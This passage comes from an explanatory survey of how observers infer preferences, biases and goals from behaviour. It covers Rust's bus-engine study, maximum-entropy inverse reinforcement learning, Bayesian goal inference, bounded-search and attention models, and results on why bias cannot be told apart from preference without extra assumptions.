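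Rust wanted to estimate how expensive Zurcher thought a replacement was and how fast he thought maintenance costs rose with mileage. His algorithm tries a pair of values for these, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates how probable each of Zurcher's monthly decisions would have been. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole record, then adjusts the values and repeats until the likelihood stops rising. Each try took about four minutes on a personal computer of the time.

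The average replacement cost of $9,499 for the newer buses set the scale in dollars. On that scale, Zurcher acted as if monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones. This explained why he replaced engines sooner on the newer buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

#### Testing for short-sightedness

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. With a discount factor of 0, the model describes a reward-myopic agent that considers only the current month. The model fitted the data better with a discount factor of 0.9999. If Zurcher had been myopic, the chance of so large an improvement would have been about 3% for the newer buses, 5% for the older ones and less than 0.1% for both groups together. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected an error in how the original analysis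 had coded mileage and got almost the same results.

The estimates from the myopic version were also hard to believe. A myopic manager replaces an engine only when this month's savings cover the whole expense, so Zurcher would have had to think that monthly costs rose by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. But the statistical test relies on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust allowed a more flexible curve, the two versions fitted almost equally well. The argument against myopia therefore depends partly on what people know about the cost of running buses, because behaviour alone can't always determine both an agent's rewards and how far ahead it looks.

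#### Predicting choices at new prices

An observer who has estimated an agent's preferences can predict its behaviour in a changed environment by solving the planning problem again with those preferences. Rust did this to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace if they were cheaper or more expensive. The price had hardly varied in the past, so he couldn't have predicted this from a simple summary of the records. The myopic and forward-looking versions of his model agreed at the actual price, but the myopic one predicted a much stronger response to price changes.

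Rust couldn't check these predictions, but other researchers have since checked similar ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes work in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, then used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is stronger evidence for the method than a good fit to old records.

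### Learning what drivers want

Economists call models like Rust's dynamic discrete choice models. Computer scientists developed a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, mainly to train machines from examples when nobody could write down the reward function. Early versions searched for rewards that made the demonstrated behaviour better than every alternative by some margin. But real demonstrations include detours and wrong turns, and the observer's list of relevant features is never complete.

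In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this using the principle of maximum entropy. An observer can describe each route by features such as its length and number of left turns, and many policies would produce the same average features as the real drivers. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random of these policies, because choosing it adds no assumptions beyond matching those averages. In its later form, which also handles chance events in the environment, the principle leads back to softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation.

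The algorithm compares the average features of real trips with the averages the model predicts, and adjusts the weight on each feature until the two averages match. Suppose two routes are identical except that one has an extra left turn, and drivers take that route on 27% of trips. With a weight of 0 on the extra turn, the model predicts 50%. The algorithm lowers the weight until the prediction reaches 27%, at a weight of about −1.

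Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report a success rate of nearly 80% on trips it hadn't been fitted to. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The noise model can be used on this scale because each trip simply adds a term to the likelihood, which a computer can calculate and increase step by step.

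### Guessing somebody's goal

Psychologists have used the same assumption to explain how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a figure moving through a simple maze and asked which of several places it was heading for. Their model combines softmax choice with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

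Suppose an agent has one of two possible goals, one to the left and one to the right, and each step it takes has an 88% chance of being towards its true goal and a 12% chance of being away from it. An observer who starts with even odds gives the left-hand goal a probability of 88% after one step to the left, 98% after two, and 88% again if the agent then takes a step back. An observer who assumed that the agent never made mistakes would have ruled out the left-hand goal after that step back.

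People's guesses were fairly close to the output of models that treat mistakes as random noise. This is evidence about how observers interpret actions, but the people they watch may not make mistakes at random.

### Options that are nearly the same

The formula can give badly wrong predictions when some options are nearly the same. Suppose somebody can walk around a table on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally good. The model predicts that they will go left half the time. If the observer lists ten paths on the right that differ by a few centimetres, the model treats each as a separate option, and the predicted probability of going left falls to one in eleven.

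In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) propose a model that accounts for how similar the options are, so adding more options on the right no longer greatly lowers the probability of going left. Robots are especially likely to have this problem because an arm can follow countless almost identical paths. They tested the model on a robot arm with seven joints that learns from people's demonstrations.

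Both derivations help to explain what goes wrong. The formula assumes that the hidden terms are independent, but they should be nearly the same for two nearly identical paths. In the other derivation, the default policy doesn't have to treat every path equally. If it gives half its probability to the left and divides the other half among the ten paths on the right, the agent goes left half the time again. But then the observer has to decide which paths count as the same.

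Splitting the decision into two steps, first a side and then a path, doesn't solve the problem if the agent plans with the soft Bellman equation. Under that equation, having ten paths raises the value of the right side, so the probability of going left is still one in eleven. With the ordinary Bellman equation, it would be one half. Rawat and Rust criticise methods that use the ordinary equation because those methods give a higher probability to paths with fewer branches, even when the rewards are equal. That criticism is fair if the branches are different routes, but not if they are copies of one route.

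### The same mistake every day

The standard model also has a more basic limit. It draws new noise independently for every choice, so it makes a long run of the same mistake very unlikely, as in the procrastination problem. Suppose somebody faces the same ten choices every day, and the better option is always worth 2 more than the other. For a month, they get nine choices right and the tenth wrong every day. An observer who fits a single α to this record will set it at about 1.1, because 90% of the choices are right. The model then predicts that each of the ten choices will go wrong about one day in ten, which greatly underestimates how often the tenth goes wrong and predicts mistakes in the other nine that never happen.

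The assumption of fresh noise can fail even when the agent isn't making mistakes. Rust tested it by checking whether Zurcher's decision in the previous month helped to predict his current one, which it shouldn't once the model accounts for mileage. Rust found no strong evidence against the assumption for the older buses, but the newer buses and the combined sample clearly violated it. He suggested that lasting differences between individual buses might be the reason.

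Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has adapted these methods to boundedly rational agents. Some methods let the hidden terms persist from one choice to the next, but they take much more computation. A model with a persistent term could describe someone who puts off the same job every day. But the hidden term is part of the reward, so a persistent term that favours waiting is mathematically the same as a preference for waiting, even if the person sincerely means to do the job tomorrow.

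## The case for fitting bias parameters together with preferences

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a paper deadline and then misses it anyway. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted this outcome. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take, a common tendency that psychologists call the planning fallacy. But an observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

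An observer who knows the usual direction of an agent's mistake can correct for it. The observer describes the mistake with a number, the bias parameter, and estimates that number together with the agent's preferences. This is called joint inference.

### The method

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes an agent with six parameters:

$$\theta = \langle U, \alpha, b_0, k, \nu, C \rangle$$

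U is the agent's utility function, α its noise parameter and b₀ its initial belief about the state of the world. The constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts, ν records whether it is naive or sophisticated, and C is the number of steps after which a myopic agent's planning or learning stops. The observer then does the following:

1. List the candidate agents, each with its own setting of the six parameters, and give each a prior probability.
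2. For each candidate, work out what it would have believed before each action, starting from b₀ and applying Bayes' rule to everything the agent has observed.
3. Run the candidate's planner, with its discounting and its cutoff, to get the expected utility of every available action. Turn these utilities into probabilities with the softmax formula.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions that the agent really took, and multiply the result by the candidate's prior probability.
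5. Divide by the total for all the candidates, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, if the agent took action a_i in state s_i with belief b_i,

$$P(\theta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, b_i, U, \alpha, k, \nu, C)$$

To learn about one parameter, such as how much the agent values a reward, the observer takes each possible value of that parameter and adds up the probabilities of the candidates with that value.

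The standard noise model is the special case where k is 0 and C is unlimited. If the list includes such agents, the observer can still conclude that somebody plans well. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. Eight possible rewards, five noise levels and five discount constants make 200 candidates. Adding ten initial beliefs, two types of discounter and six cutoffs raises the total to 24,000.

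### Eight days of waiting

The textbook applies this method to the procrastination problem, in which working has a utility of −1 and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The observer knows these two numbers, but not the size of the reward, the agent's noise or its discount constant. The agent waits eight days and works on the ninth, its last chance.

The textbook compares two models. The optimal model includes only agents that don't discount, with rewards from 0.5 to 8 and noise parameters from 0.1 to 1,000. The discounting model adds naive discounters, with k between 0.5 and 4. With two days left and no work done, the optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that the agent will still do the work, while the discounting model gives about 0.2.

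The optimal model's figure is so low because an agent that doesn't discount and rarely makes mistakes would wait for eight days only if the reward were 0.5, which is too small to be worth the work. An agent that chooses almost at random could also wait that long, but the chance of it waiting eight times in a row is less than 1 in 200. By the ninth day, an observer using the optimal model is more than 99% sure that the reward is 0.5.

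The discounting model has more ways to explain the delay. The table shows what agents with almost no noise would do.

| Discount constant k | Rewards at which the agent waits for eight days | Rewards at which it then works on the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.5, 2 | none |
| 2 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | all eight rewards | 6, 7, 8 |

Of the 40 combinations of reward and discount constant, 16 produce eight days of waiting, and 4 of those 16 lead to work on the ninth day. These counts alone would give a 0.25 probability of work on the ninth day, but including the noisier candidates lowers it to about 0.2. The probability is this low because many of the agents that wait will never do the work, either because the reward is too small or they discount it too steeply.

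When the agent works on the ninth day, the optimal model implies that the reward is large after all and that the agent is extremely noisy, since it passed the reward up eight times. In the discounting model, the noise estimate hardly changes. Among the agents in the table, the average reward is about 3 for the 16 that wait and about 6 for the 4 that then work.

These explanations predict different behavior on the next task of the same kind. Under the optimal model, the agent is now so noisy that it has roughly an even chance of working on the first day, whereas the discounting model predicts that it will probably leave the work to the last day again.

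The observer can also compare the discounting model with the optimal one. With the textbook's priors, the full record of eight days of waiting and one of work is about a hundred times as probable under the discounting model, even though that model spreads its prior probability over five times as many candidates. If the agent had worked on the first day, the comparison would have slightly favoured the optimal model, so an observer who allows for a bias won't always infer one.

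### Liking chocolate or not looking ahead

In the chocolate problem, an agent that doesn't try the unknown option may like chocolate a great deal, or it may not look far ahead. In the textbook's example, an observer sees the agent choose chocolate on its first trial. The observer knows that champagne is worth 20 to the agent and that the agent thinks the unknown option has a 0.3 chance of giving champagne. The value of chocolate is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 19, or 25.

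With ten trials to go, a full planner would try the unknown option unless chocolate was worth more than 16.2. An observer who sees the agent choose chocolate and assumes full planning therefore concludes that chocolate is worth 17, 18, 19 or 25. With only two trials to go, the threshold is 9.2, so the same choice is much weaker evidence that the agent likes chocolate.

The other model in the comparison allows for reward-myopic agents, with a 40% prior probability that the agent looks only one step ahead. Such an agent chooses chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many trials remain. With the textbook's priors, the average estimates of chocolate's value are as follows:

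| | Two trials left | Ten trials left |
|---|---|---|
| Observer assumes full planning | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| Observer allows for reward-myopia | 14.6 | 15.0 |

More trials make exploring more valuable, so a full planner who still doesn't explore must like chocolate even more. The observer who allows for myopia can instead attribute the same choice to a short planning horizon. With ten trials left, this observer's probability that the agent looks only one step ahead rises from 40% to 54%.

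If the agent is reward-myopic and values chocolate at 10, the observer who assumes full planning rules out that value after a single choice. This observer would see no reason to suggest the unknown option, even though the agent would do better on average by trying it. According to the textbook, people choosing restaurants or media channels are in a similar position, because they know some options well and others hardly at all.

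A single choice of chocolate can't show which explanation is right. The observer who allows for myopia is better off mainly because they remain uncertain, and how uncertain they are depends on the priors. If the prior probability of looking only one step ahead had been 1% instead of 40%, the two observers would have disagreed much less.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues apply joint inference to Alice and Beth, who are walking through a grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In their 2016 paper, an agent has utilities, beliefs, a noise parameter, a discount constant and a type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting), but no cutoff for myopia. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting because its benefit is immediate.

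#### What a route reveals

Alice sets off for the café and stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Evans and colleagues found that, in their model, either a lot of noise or naive discounting could explain this. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because otherwise she wouldn't have headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival, a meal at the café is worth x one step after arrival, and k is 1. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café is 8. The doughnut is then worth 6/6 = 1 to Alice and the café x/10, so she heads for the café only if x is above 10. Later she is one step from the other doughnut shop and three from the café. The doughnut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café x/5, so she gives in and buys a doughnut only if x is below 15. Since she did both, we can infer from her route that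 x is between 10 and 15.

Beth's longer route narrows the range further. If it adds two steps, the café is worth x/12 to her at the start, so she takes the detour only if x is above 12. If x were above 15, she wouldn't need the detour, because she could walk past the doughnuts.

Beth's route has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed. She may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café when she found out. The model gives this explanation a high probability only when Beth strongly believes the noodle shop is open and likes noodles. The observer can't estimate her preferences separately from her beliefs, because her taste for noodles has no effect on her route if she thinks the shop is closed.

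#### Preferring what one chooses less often

In another test, the same agent makes three trips. On two of them it eats at a doughnut shop, and on the other it takes Beth's roundabout route and eats at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as a mistake. Its predictions about what the agent will do next are then very uncertain.

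The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though the agent chose it only once. A person who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take a detour to avoid them. The probability is higher if the observer initially considers heavy noise less likely, because noise is the main alternative explanation for the detour. Three trips are still weak evidence, since 0.59 is not far above one half.

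#### How people explain the same routes

Alice is fictional, so nobody can check these conclusions against her real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared their model with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips which suggested that the agent liked the café best. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

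In the second experiment, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route and 40 did so for Beth's, with no information about the agent's preferences or knowledge. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Some thought, for instance, that Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she liked the other one more. The model's three most likely explanations matched the participants' in both cases. It gave temptation a lower probability because that explanation works only if the utilities are within a narrow range, as in the example above.

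In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, close to the model's 0.59. But the paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone would have said doughnuts.

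These experiments show that people take biases and false beliefs into account when they interpret what others do, but not that people are right to do so. The researchers list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

### Search budgets

The discount constant and the myopia cutoff are simple descriptions of an agent's limits. An agent facing a large problem may be limited more by how much of it the agent explores before acting. A reward-myopic agent is also a poor model of somebody pursuing a single distant goal, such as reaching the summit of a mountain.

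*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while, acts on the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. Its search budget η is the maximum number of states it can explore in one search. Each time the agent plans, it draws a new budget from a negative binomial distribution, as if it might lose patience after every state. With the settings used in most of the paper's tests, the budget averages 38 states, but it is below 10 about 10% of the time and at least 100 about 4% of the time.

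The agent usually explores the states with the lowest scores. A state's score is the length of the route to it plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the state it reached last. If that state is a dead end, the agent has to turn back, and it can't undo some of its mistakes.

#### Inferring the goal as the agent moves

An observer using the standard noise model has to solve the whole planning problem for every possible goal before the agent moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by planning only as far as they need to. Their algorithm works like this:

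1. Guess several goals, and for each one imagine several partial plans that the agent might have made.
2. When the agent moves, give more weight to the guesses that predicted the move.
3. If an imagined plan has run out, extend it by imagining another search with a new random budget.
4. If only a few guesses have most of the weight, copy those and drop the others.

At any moment, the total weight on the plans for a goal is the probability of that goal.

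One test uses a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent picks up a key and walks towards the blue gem, then turns back for a second key it needs. A perfect planner would have collected both keys on the way. Under the noise model, a step back can be a random slip that corrects another random slip, so the yellow gem still looks like a likely goal even after the agent turns back. The search model explains the whole path as the result of a short first search that found the first key but not the second door.

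Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such examples. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the search model's and 0.51 with the noise model's. This is a small pilot study, but the researchers chose examples with failures and backtracking because the two models should disagree about them.

The tests of accuracy were less one-sided. The researchers compared their method with a noise model that sampled states at random and with an "oracle" version that was given the agents' paths in advance. The table shows how often each method gave the highest probability to the correct goal after three quarters of the path.

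| Task | Search model | Noise model | Noise model told the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting computer attacks | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noise model did no better than guessing in two of the tasks because its calculations never finished. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the calculations were easy and the noise model did better than the search model. The search model's main advantage in these results is that an observer can use it when there are too many states for the usual method. It also did better than the oracle version early in the path on three of the four tasks.

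The search model itself generated most of the imperfect paths in this comparison, which gave it an advantage. In a separate test on paths from five people, it identified the correct goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word task.

The method infers a goal and some likely searches from each path, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular person tends to search. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the parameters of the budget distribution by hand.

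### Running time

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate an agent's search limits from its behaviour. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the orange route isn't any longer. The standard noise model can't explain this change because it uses each star's value after a perfect search, and those values are the same in both cases. A limited search can explain it, because the agent may fail to find the orange route.

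In their model, β is how long the agent runs its planning algorithm. The observer doesn't see β, so the probability of an action is an average over all its possible values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta \mid \eta_i)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, \beta)$$

Here π gives the probability of each action after planning for running time β with rewards R, and η_i describes how often agent i uses each running time. The observer chooses R and η_i to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Agents in a group can share rewards but have different running times.

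This would normally require running the planner again for every value of β. Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which an agent can stop at any point to get an answer. If the observer runs such an algorithm for 20 steps and saves its answer after every step, a single run gives the answers for all running times from 1 to 20 steps.

#### Routes

The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and then used a rough estimate of how good their position was. The method recovered these five numbers almost perfectly. The standard model's noise parameter did not differ significantly between the agents, so it could not be used to tell how far they looked ahead.

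The running-time model correctly predicted the agents' next actions 44% of the time, and the noise model 20%. Both figures are surprisingly low for a maze with four directions, where a random guess should be right about 25% of the time. The recovered budgets are therefore clearer evidence than the accuracy. But they show only that the method works when its assumptions are true, because the researchers generated the routes with the same model that they fitted.

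#### Language

The second test used records of 948 games between people, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker might say "purple" for a purple patch even if another patch is also purple. A speaker who thinks about what the listener will understand might say "blue" if the patch is the bluer of the two. In this test, β is the number of times the speaker goes through this reasoning about the other player.

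Jacob and colleagues found that the least successful players behaved like literal speakers, while better players sometimes reasoned about the listener. But modelling this difference hardly helped to predict which colour a speaker meant. A model that treated every speaker as literal was 83.3% accurate. When games were grouped by the players' skill, the running-time model was 84.0% accurate and the noise model 83.9%. When games were grouped by difficulty, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%.

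#### Chess

The third test used human chess games. Here β is the number of positions a player examines in a tree search, and the observer assumes that the players want to win. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to suggest moves and judge positions. Then they fitted running times to about 75,000 moves.

The estimated running times were longer for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. The result for time per move is the most convincing, because the rules of a game limit how long a player can think. The researchers estimated a separate distribution for each type of game, but gave the model no information about which types allowed more time. The estimates therefore seem to measure something real about how much people search.

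The improvement in prediction was again small. The running-time model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% when every player had the same fixed running time and 42.1% with no search. The closest competing model, which kept the running time fixed and varied how much players relied on their first instinct, predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%.

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour might therefore gain little from fitting a running time. The estimate is more useful for deciding how to help. A chess player who searches too little may need more time, while someone who couldn't find the route to the orange star may need only a hint about the first turn. Under the noise model, both look like people who make random mistakes.

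### Attention

An agent can search thoroughly and still go wrong because its model leaves something out. Banerjee and colleagues try to estimate from a person's driving what that person tends to leave out. They call this attention-aware inverse planning.

They start from value-guided construal, in which a driver plans with a few chosen details, and add a term H for habits of attention to each construal's score, VOR. The probability that a driver in state s picks construal C is

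$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto e^{\,VOR(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}, \qquad H_\lambda(s,C) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)$$

Each φ counts the objects of one kind in the construal, such as visible ice patches, and λ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. Somebody who learned to drive in North Dakota may have a positive λ for ice, while somebody from southern California may have a negative one.

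The observer sees the driver's path but not the construal, so they have to add up the probability of the path over every construal that the driver might have used:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C \Big[\prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$$

The product is the probability of the driver's actions if they planned with construal C. The last factor is the probability that they picked C at the start. They then keep C for the whole trip.

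Suppose the road has one ice patch, and including it in the construal raises the score by 5. A driver goes around the patch if the construal includes it and drives over it otherwise. The probability of leaving it out is 1/(1 + e^(5+λ)). This is less than 1% for an unbiased driver, 50% if λ is −5 and over 99% if λ is −10. If a driver crosses the ice on nine trips out of ten, the best estimate of λ is therefore about −7.2.

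#### A thousand simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of streets with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. Hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers, drawing each driver's biases for ice patches, cones and parked cars at random between −50 and 50. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenes.

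The method recovered the biases for cones and ice well, but its estimates of the bias for parked cars were much less accurate because that bias has less effect on the driver's path. Leaving out a cone directly ahead loses at most 10 points, so a moderate bias can outweigh that loss and change the path. Leaving out a parked car directly ahead loses up to 200 points, because the driver hits the car and never reaches the goal. Even a bias of −50 can't outweigh that loss, so a driver with this bias avoids the parked car just as one with a bias of +50 does.

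Biases with more serious consequences were therefore harder to recover. This is partly reassuring, because a bias that never changes what the driver does is harmless in those scenes. But the same bias could matter in a scene where the parked car is less obviously dangerous, and the observer would have little idea what the driver would do there.

#### Could unusual rewards explain the same paths?

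An observer could instead assume the driver notices everything and crosses the ice because they like driving on it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation with inverse reinforcement learning. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the method the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal. They let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the discount rate and two kinds of random noise.

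Even the best combination fitted poorly. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first. The fitted driver was also much noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A driver who likes ice but knows it is slippery still plans for the chance of slipping, unlike one whose model leaves slipping out.

The researchers chose this scene to show that rewards can't always stand in for a limit on attention. One example is enough to show that, but not how often the problem arises. A more flexible set of rewards might also have fitted better.

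#### Scenes from real roads

The last test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Banerjee and colleagues chose scenes in which the driver had to deal with other vehicles, for example while merging onto a highway. Planning separately with every construal would have taken too long, so they used a pretrained driving network that came with their simulator and hid vehicles from it. Each construal contained only one other vehicle, and evaluating all 166 construals took an hour.

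The three biases were about where the other vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was on a collision course. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recovered the biases reliably from 80 nine-second trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The estimates were less accurate with less data.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the biases of simulated drivers only, although the scenes and the other vehicles' movements came from real traffic. The simulated drivers chose their construals exactly as the method assumes, and the researchers supplied the method with the drivers' rewards. The researchers haven't yet shown that the method can recover the biases of human drivers, or estimate biases and rewards together. They name both as next steps.

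## Whether bias can be told apart from preference

The observers in these studies always started with a list of possible biases. Without that list, even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what that person wanted.

### Any behaviour fits any preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

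They prove that every reward function belongs to at least one such pair. The proof takes one line, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs π. Watching the agent for longer can't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy.

Suppose a man smokes every day. Most people would say that he wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three much cruder pairs that fit any policy, including his:

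| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and does what he actually does | 0 for everything |

Someone who wanted to help him would buy him cigarettes under the first description, take them away under the second, and have no reason to do anything under the third.

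The second pair illustrates a general trick. Any planner has an opposite that treats rewards as penalties and vice versa. If a planner and a set of rewards fit the behaviour, the opposite planner with the opposite rewards fits it equally well. In the softmax formula, this means changing the sign of both the noise parameter α and the utilities, which leaves their product unchanged. Observers who fit α normally consider only positive values, but no behaviour could justify that restriction.

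A helper that assumes nothing about how a person plans can't even guarantee a small loss. Suppose it must choose one of two options for the person, each worth between −1 and 1 to them. Choosing either one outright could leave the person 2 worse off than the other option would have, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin could still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

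### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest pair doesn't pick out the true one. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument starts with a program for a fitting pair. A few more instructions apply the planner to the rewards and produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three crude pairs. Each crude pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. A pair and its opposite also have nearly the same length, because their programs differ only by two minus signs.

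These proofs assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. The result would fail in a language designed to express the true pair in a single symbol. Even where the proofs hold, simplicity could help somewhat. If an observer halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit, and the extra instructions take 10 bits, the true pair could still be up to about 1,000 times as probable as a crude pair before any evidence.

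Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the crude ones, and they give good reasons to expect this, though they have not proved it. A full description of a person's biases would have to include, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so a description that one person finds reasonable contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

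Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the crude pairs. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be equally complex would exclude them, but a mixture that uses one crude pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

So the observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about what others want. The weak assumption that people tend to do what is good for them by their own standards is enough to rule out the opposite pair. Deciding how far the smoker's cravings are part of what he wants requires assuming much more.

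### Patience and present bias

Economists had encountered a narrower version of this problem, in which the agent plans correctly but the observer doesn't know how much it cares about the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* illustrates the difficulty with a reward function in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it.

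Suppose the workshop owner services a worn machine 88% of the time and runs it 12% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) would assign rewards of ln 0.88 = −0.13 to servicing and ln 0.12 = −2.12 to running. With α at 1, the soft Bellman equation gives the worn machine a value of ln(0.88 + 0.12) = 0. The good machine's value is also 0, because its two probabilities add up to 1. Every action therefore leads to a future of the same value, so the discount factor doesn't affect what the owner does, and the same rewards fit an owner who cares only about today and one who plans for decades.

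Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that if an observer knows the distribution of the noise, the discount factor and the reward for one action in every state, the agent's behaviour determines all the other rewards. Kang calls the action with the known reward an anchor. The observer has to supply the discount factor because, without further restrictions, every possible value fits the behaviour perfectly with some set of rewards.

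For example, if 88% of people take a course that will be worth 10 to them next year, and α is 1, then taking the course must be worth 2 more to them now than skipping it. A discount factor of 0.9 and an effort of 7 would produce this difference, but so would a discount factor of 0.5 and an effort of 3.

An observer can tell these explanations apart if something changes the future benefit but not the present effort. Suppose the same course is worth 12 to people in another town. About 98% of them would take it if the discount factor is 0.9, and about 95% if it is 0.5. This comparison assumes that the course is no harder in the second town, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The choices alone can't confirm that assumption. Rust's test of whether Harold Zurcher looked ahead also depended on an assumption about how maintenance costs rose with mileage.

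Even a correct exclusion restriction may not determine the discount factor uniquely. In a longer problem, the value of the future also depends on the discount factor. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that the equation the observer has to solve can therefore have more than one solution, though only finitely many.

Present bias adds two unknowns, the weight β on everything after the present and the agent's belief about its own future β. Someone with a β of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit of 10 next year at 4.5, and so does someone with no present bias and a discount factor of 0.45. But a benefit of 10 two years away is worth 4.05 to the first and 2.03 to the second. If people also have a choice to make next year, their decision today depends on what they expect to choose then, so the observer also has to tell naive people from sophisticated ones.

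Hanming Fang and Yang Wang (2015) claimed that exclusion restrictions generally make all these parameters identifiable. They applied their method to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety. Abbring and Daljord replied in a published comment that the claim is empty. Fang and Wang's theorem was that their model is "generically" identified, but as they define the term, this can be true even if no values of the model's parameters are identifiable. Abbring and Daljord also found errors in the proof.

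The estimates about mammograms therefore lack the general guarantee that Fang and Wang had offered. Present bias may still be identifiable, but researchers need to prove that it is for the particular model and restrictions they use.

### Noisy foresight that looks like impatience

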